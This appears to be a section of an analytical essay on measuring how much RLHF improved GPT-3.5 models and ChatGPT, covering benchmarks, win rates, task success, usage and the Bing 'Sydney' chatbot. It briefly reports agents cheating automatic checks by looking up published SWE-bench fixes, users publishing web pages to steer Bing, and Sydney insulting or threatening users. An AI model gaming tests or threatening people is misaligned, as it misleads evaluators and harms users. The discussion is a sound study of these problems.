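Measuring people's success takes far more effort than collecting votes. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work to compare a few pairs of small models. Mozannar and colleagues had only about 25 to 35 programmers per model, so most of the differences they found could be due to chance.

Suppose that 60% of users succeed with an SFT model and 65% with the RLHF model made from it. An evaluator would need about 1,470 people per group, by the formula for A/B tests, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 2,940 people in total, more than twice the size of the medical trial. Paying each of them Merali's basic rate of $15 for one task would cost about $44,000. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains large models, so money alone doesn't explain why such comparisons are rare.

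Testing a model alone is cheaper, but the result depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. MiMo's base model solved an average of 37.7% of the software tasks on a single attempt. Given eight attempts, it solved 59.4% of them at least once (pass@8) but only 16.4% every time.

Whether a study finds that models help or hurt can depend on its choice of tasks. In the programming study, models reduced the time spent on data-handling tasks by 26% but increased the time spent on algorithmic problems by 11%. Merali's participants earned $1.58 more per minute with a model on writing and analysis tasks. On tasks that involved several steps with other software, they earned only $0.34 more, and that increase could be due to chance. The models in that experiment had only a text chat, so current agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

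A test of checkable tasks favours reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), just as win rates favour preference training, because the easiest tasks to include are the kind that RLVR trains on. The test can therefore overstate how much RLVR helps in ordinary use, where nobody has written the checks in advance.

Automatic checks can also be wrong or open to cheating. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment passed simple tests without solving the problem. An agent with internet access could look up the published fix for a software task, which would count as a success on SWE-bench. Qin and colleagues found signs of this in only 17 of 24,000 attempts, but they audited only base models. Reinforcement learning could make the behaviour more common if the training rewarded it.

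### Work without a checkable result

Writing and brainstorming usually have no result to check, so evaluators sometimes measure effort, on the theory that a useful draft needs little further work. In an experiment on writing metaphors, Lee and colleagues found that people made the fewest edits to suggestions from text-davinci-001, a post-trained model, but spent less time and made fewer queries per sentence with the base model. Whether post-training saved effort therefore depended on the measure.

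Expert grades can cover some of this work, but they make task success more like approval. Merali's graders and the evaluators behind the Remote Labor Index also gave opinions about what they read or saw. Their opinions deserve more weight when they know the field, have enough time and compare the work with what the client asked for. They may still favour polished work, and an expert who spends an hour on a report can give it a good grade despite an error that takes a day to find.

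Even an expert may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's personal advice succeeded. If someone follows its advice on whether to leave a job, the result may take years to appear, and nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. An evaluator can check whether the chatbot got the facts right and asked about the person's savings, but the user's opinion may be the only available measure of the advice as a whole.

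## The GPT-3.5 models as a test case

Christiano based his estimate of RLHF's effect on two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both belonged to the GPT-3.5 family behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the first by imitation and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The two models come closest to the comparison that he and Habryka needed, but they aren't a controlled experiment because OpenAI never published all the differences between them.

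### How OpenAI trained each model

OpenAI described the training methods in a "model index for researchers", which it published in late 2022 and later took down. Before the index appeared, people outside the company didn't know that text-davinci-002 was built on a newer base model than GPT-3, and the name GPT-3.5 wasn't public. Habryka's premise that ChatGPT was essentially GPT-3 plus RLHF had therefore been natural until shortly before he wrote.

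| Model | Released | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | GPT-3, pretraining only |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 base model, pretrained on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, including on highly rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | PPO against a reward model |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 model trained for dialogue, with RLHF |

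The word "supervised" fits text-davinci-002 only loosely. OpenAI trained it with a method called FeedME, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues explain in *GPT-Fathom* (2023). The model was fine-tuned on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike said these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't say whether the mix included models trained with RLHF. If it did, a comparison with text-davinci-003 would give RLHF too little credit because of credit leakage.

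It is also unclear what text-davinci-003 was built on. Zheng and colleagues treat it as text-davinci-002 with PPO added. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an early outside attempt to reconstruct how the models were related, traces both models and ChatGPT back to code-davinci-002. According to an OpenAI help page, the training data for code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 all ended in June 2021. A shared base model would explain the matching dates, but separate pretraining runs could also have the same cut-off.

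Even with a shared base, the later training data may have differed. OpenAI stated in its model index that it generally trained its models on the best datasets available at the time, and text-davinci-003 came out months after text-davinci-002. In between, OpenAI could have collected better prompts, hired better raters or added some pretraining. Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that their comparisons of OpenAI's models may not be a rigorous test of any one method.

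### The new base model

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's old and new models on the same benchmarks with the same settings. They included text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had made by applying SFT and FeedME to GPT-3, so their results fill a four-cell table like the invented one that showed earlier why order matters. The figures are plain averages over the 23 benchmarks where a higher score is better. They combine several kinds of score, so they are only a rough summary.

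| | Base model | After supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.8 | 53.1 |

The new base model adds 28.7 points if we count it before supervised tuning and 19.8 if we count it after. Supervised tuning raises GPT-3's score by 8.1 points and lowers GPT-3.5's by 0.8. The Shapley values are 24.2 points for the base model and 3.7 for the tuning, so on this measure the base model accounts for nearly 90% of the progress from davinci to text-davinci-002. This strongly supports Christiano's claim that GPT-3.5 was much more capable than its predecessor.

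It doesn't follow that size made the difference. OpenAI hasn't disclosed code-davinci-002's parameter count or training compute. Its training data were about two years more recent than GPT-3's and contained far more code, and it could process longer text. *GPT-Fathom* and *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* both suspect that the code improved its reasoning, though the second says there was no hard evidence of this. It also suggests that OpenAI had already tuned code-davinci-002 on instructions. If that is right, part of the gain credited to the base model came from something close to SFT, although OpenAI's index calls it a base model.

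The contribution of supervised tuning depends on the prompt as well as the base model. On HellaSwag, the tuned model, text-davinci-002, scored 14 points higher than its base, code-davinci-002, when given no worked examples (53.3 against 39.2), but seven points lower when given ten (66.4 against 73.4).

The DROP benchmark also distorts the average. Supervised tuning raised the DROP score from 10.7 to 47.7, perhaps because the base model kept writing after the right answer. Without DROP, tuning GPT-3.5 lowers the average score by 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

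### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 on benchmarks

Text-davinci-003 averaged 58.0 on the same 23 benchmarks, 4.9 points more than text-davinci-002, and did better on 20 of them. If the two models differed only in the use of PPO, this would be a larger gain from preference training than most of those in the section on academic benchmarks. The gain looks less impressive in the individual scores.

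| Benchmark | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 29.2 | 28.2 | 38.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 84.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, writing out the working | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 18.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

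On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002 by 12 points but only matched the base model. If OpenAI started PPO from text-davinci-002, RLHF recovered the 12 points that supervised tuning had lost. But OpenAI may have started from a different, more lightly tuned model, as it did for InstructGPT. That model might have kept the base model's mathematical ability, in which case RLHF added little or nothing. The published scores are equally consistent with a 12-point gain from RLHF and with no gain.

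Mixing pretraining text into PPO, which restored InstructGPT's benchmark scores, is another possible cause. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* suggests that it may explain why text-davinci-003 was better than its predecessor at learning from examples in the prompt. If so, the gain came from the same training stage as RLHF but not from human preferences.

When the models had to answer GSM8K problems straight away, text-davinci-003's lead shrank from 12 points to 0.4. Its lead on MMLU also shrank, from 9.4 points with written reasoning to 1.9 without it. text-davinci-003 seems to have become better at working through problems in writing, or at least at doing so in the expected form, and to have learned little new mathematics. Natural Questions doesn't fit this account, since it tests factual knowledge and text-davinci-003 still gained ten points.

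HumanEval comes closest to measuring task success here, because it checks whether a short program passes its tests. Success on the first attempt nearly doubled, but with 100 attempts per problem the two models differed by only 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. Zheng and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF help a model solve on its first attempt problems it could already solve given many attempts. Yue and colleagues later found much the same for RLVR.

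Some of the gain on first attempts may come from the test settings. Zheng and colleagues generated the programs at a temperature of 0.8, which makes a model choose unlikely words fairly often. They found that high temperatures hurt first attempts but help when a model gets many attempts, and that the harm is generally greater for base models. RLHF tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, so random sampling probably caused fewer errors in text-davinci-003. A developer could have closed part of the gap by lowering the temperature of text-davinci-002.

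HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford, ranked the models by "mean win rate", the share of other models that a model outscores, averaged over the benchmarks. This rate doesn't measure people's preferences, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that adding or removing a smaller Cohere model made text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, then HELM's top two, change places.

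Adding a model to a ranking by mean win rate can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A outscores model B on four benchmarks out of ten, so A's win rate is 40% and B's is 60%. Now add C, a slightly weaker copy of A that loses to A on all ten benchmarks and beats B on the same four. A's mean win rate rises to 70% while B's stays at 60%, so A overtakes B. Since text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are close relatives, including one of them in the ranking can change the other's position relative to the other models.

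*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a later and smaller version of HELM that covered both models, also reports that assistant models sometimes lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. This probably happened to InstructGPT on DROP. In Zheng and colleagues' DROP results, the base model was probably the one penalized, so strict marking can make post-training look either more or less helpful than it is.

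### Preferences and answer length

In its email announcing text-davinci-003, OpenAI promised better writing, more success with complex instructions and better long-form text. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested some of these claims. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback used to train text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in the result.

In one test, the models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. With no examples, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002 and did about as well as the older model did with four examples, so the older model's accuracy without examples must have been about 70% at most.

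If the models differed only in training method, RLHF helped people who simply typed a request a great deal, but did not help developers who wrote four examples. Most ChatGPT users simply type a request, so this result is more relevant to the product's success than an average over few-shot benchmarks, though it comes from a single classification task.

Scale AI also asked both models to explain their classifications. Its raters preferred text-davinci-003's explanations about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. That equals a lead of 191 Elo points, close to InstructGPT's lead of 176 over its SFT model. With 100 explanations, however, the margin of error is more than eight percentage points. The raters also worked for the company that had supplied the training feedback, so they may have shared the preferences the reward model had learned.

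Scale AI found that the newer model, text-davinci-003, wrote about 65% more text than text-davinci-002 in response to the same prompts. Its one-sentence summaries of an article averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model, and the shortest had 32. The extra text usually contained relevant information, but Scale AI recommended text-davinci-002 to anyone who needed brevity.

We can roughly correct for length using Arena's coefficient and the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed earlier. If the explanations also differed in length by 65%, the correction would lower the win rate from 75% to about 71%. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the preference, although we haven't corrected for formatting or tone.

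Some improvements are easier to verify. When asked for a rhyming poem, text-davinci-003 produced one, while text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme. The newer model also came closer to iambic pentameter on request. These gains weren't just a matter of longer responses, whatever caused them.

By contrast, a developer who had used OpenAI's models on most days for a year found that the large improvement for their work came between davinci and text-davinci-002, while the improvement from there to text-davinci-003 was much less clear. This fits Christiano's judgement that the effect was real but modest. It also fits Scale AI's classification results, because an experienced developer has learned to write prompts that compensate for a model's weaknesses.

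### ChatGPT's launch as evidence from usage

Text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF, came out two days before ChatGPT, and only developers took much notice. This is weak evidence that RLHF was not enough to cause a sensation, because two days is a very short time and ChatGPT then took all the attention. Text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model with supervised tuning, was available for months before ChatGPT without causing a similar reaction. That combination was therefore not enough either, at least when sold through an interface for developers.

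ChatGPT differed from both models in several ways at once. It had a chat window that kept track of the conversation, and anyone could use it for free. OpenAI had trained it on dialogues, including some in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Some early users thought it remembered much more of a conversation than the older models, and one person's experiment suggested that it could take in about 8,000 tokens. The stronger base model and RLHF were also new to the many people who had tried only GPT-3 or no language model at all.

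*How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* attributes most of ChatGPT's new behaviors to RLHF, including its balanced answers on politics and its refusal to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Its argument is that RLHF was the most prominent difference between ChatGPT and text-davinci-002. But the trainers who wrote example dialogues could have demonstrated both behaviors, so the model may have learned them by imitation.

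Schulman's explanation, ease of use, could refer to the chat window or the training. The growth in usage after the launch is no better as evidence about training. UBS, which made the estimate of 100 million monthly users, put average daily visitors in January 2023 at about 13 million, more than double December's level. OpenAI made only minor updates to the model between those months, so training can't explain the doubling, which probably came from news coverage and word of mouth. Together, the two estimates imply that the average user visited on about four days in January. That suggests more than a single visit out of curiosity, but it doesn't measure retention, since many of those users had only just arrived.

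None of this rules out a large effect from RLHF, and Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. We lack a comparison with a model like text-davinci-002 that was tuned on good dialogues and offered free during the same period. Without that comparison, the launch shows that the combination worked, but not which parts were necessary.

### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found the missing case. Microsoft had added a chatbot, known internally as Sydney, to its search engine Bing, and users soon published conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it by supervised learning on chat transcripts, without OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Bing showed what the next best method could do, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft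 would need RLHF to fix it.

The argument depends on a guess about the training. Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may have done the supervised tuning badly. Another participant pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

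Bing could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time. Some users published pages for it to find, hoping to steer its behaviour. The two chatbots therefore faced different attacks and had different training.

On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. This weakens one defence of Christiano's position. He attributes the failure of earlier chatbots mainly to weak underlying models, but that can't explain Sydney, whose base model was probably stronger than ChatGPT's. The episode is good evidence that post-training matters a great deal to a chatbot's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for RLHF in particular, because Microsoft didn't say how the model had been fine-tuned when it confirmed this.

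Microsoft's first remedy was a limit of five turns per conversation, introduced on 17 February, rather than a new training method. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. This supports Christiano's view that cruder techniques can fix many obvious problems, although the limit also took long conversations away from people who wanted them. Microsoft kept the service running, so "unviable" was too strong, at least for a company that could tolerate some embarrassment.

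### Behaviour under abuse

Gwern argued more generally that most benchmarks consist of ordinary tasks rather than attempts to make the model misbehave. A small difference in average accuracy between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may therefore be a poor guide to how much money each would make once hostile users got hold of it. Post-training left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged, for example, so such exams could hardly have distinguished Sydney from a well-behaved chatbot with the same base model.

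Rare failures are hard to detect in any test of normal size. Suppose one chatbot says something disastrous in one conversation out of 10,000 and another in one out of 100,000. With 13 million conversations a day, the first would produce 1,300 such incidents daily and the second 130. But in a comparison on 500 prompts, the first has about a 95% chance of making no such mistake and the second has a 99.5% chance, so their win rates would be practically identical. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot's failure rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

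Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that conversations arrive at random. An attacker looks for prompts that work, reuses them and shares them with other people. Measures of task success usually assume a user who wants the task done. An A/B test includes some hostile users, but averaging the results obscures their effect, and the damage from one widely shared conversation affects people in both groups.

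In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng and colleagues gave the models a standard set of text openings that tend to draw out toxic language, and scored the toxicity of the continuations. The score was 15.0 for both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, 9.6 for text-davinci-003 and 8.0 for the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI released to developers in March 2023. If PPO was the only relevant change, it cut toxicity by more than a third, while supervised tuning had left it unchanged. This fits the suggestion from the 2023 dispute that RLHF matters more for avoiding bad answers than for producing good ones. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and OpenAI may also have given its later models better data on toxicity.

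### The measures side by side

The table gives the results for each step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The last step uses the March 2023 version of ChatGPT's model, except for usage. A dash means that no evidence discussed here isolates the step.

| Measure | New base model | Supervised tuning (text-davinci-002) | PPO (text-davinci-003) | ChatGPT | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | – | – | About 75% over text-davinci-002, on explanations | – | Longer answers, and raters from the supplier of the training feedback |
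| Average of 23 benchmarks | 25.2 → 53.8 | 53.8 → 53.1 | 53.1 → 58.0 | 58.0 → 61.7 | Undisclosed data and starting models |
| Usage | – | – | – | About 100 million monthly users within two months | Free access, chat window and publicity |
| Task success (HumanEval, one attempt) | 0.0 → 24.2 | 24.2 → 29.3 | 29.3 → 57.6 | 57.6 → 53.9 | High temperature, and undisclosed data |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 15.6 → 15.0 | 15.0 → 15.0 | 15.0 → 9.6 | 9.6 → 8.0 | Fixed prompts in place of determined attackers |
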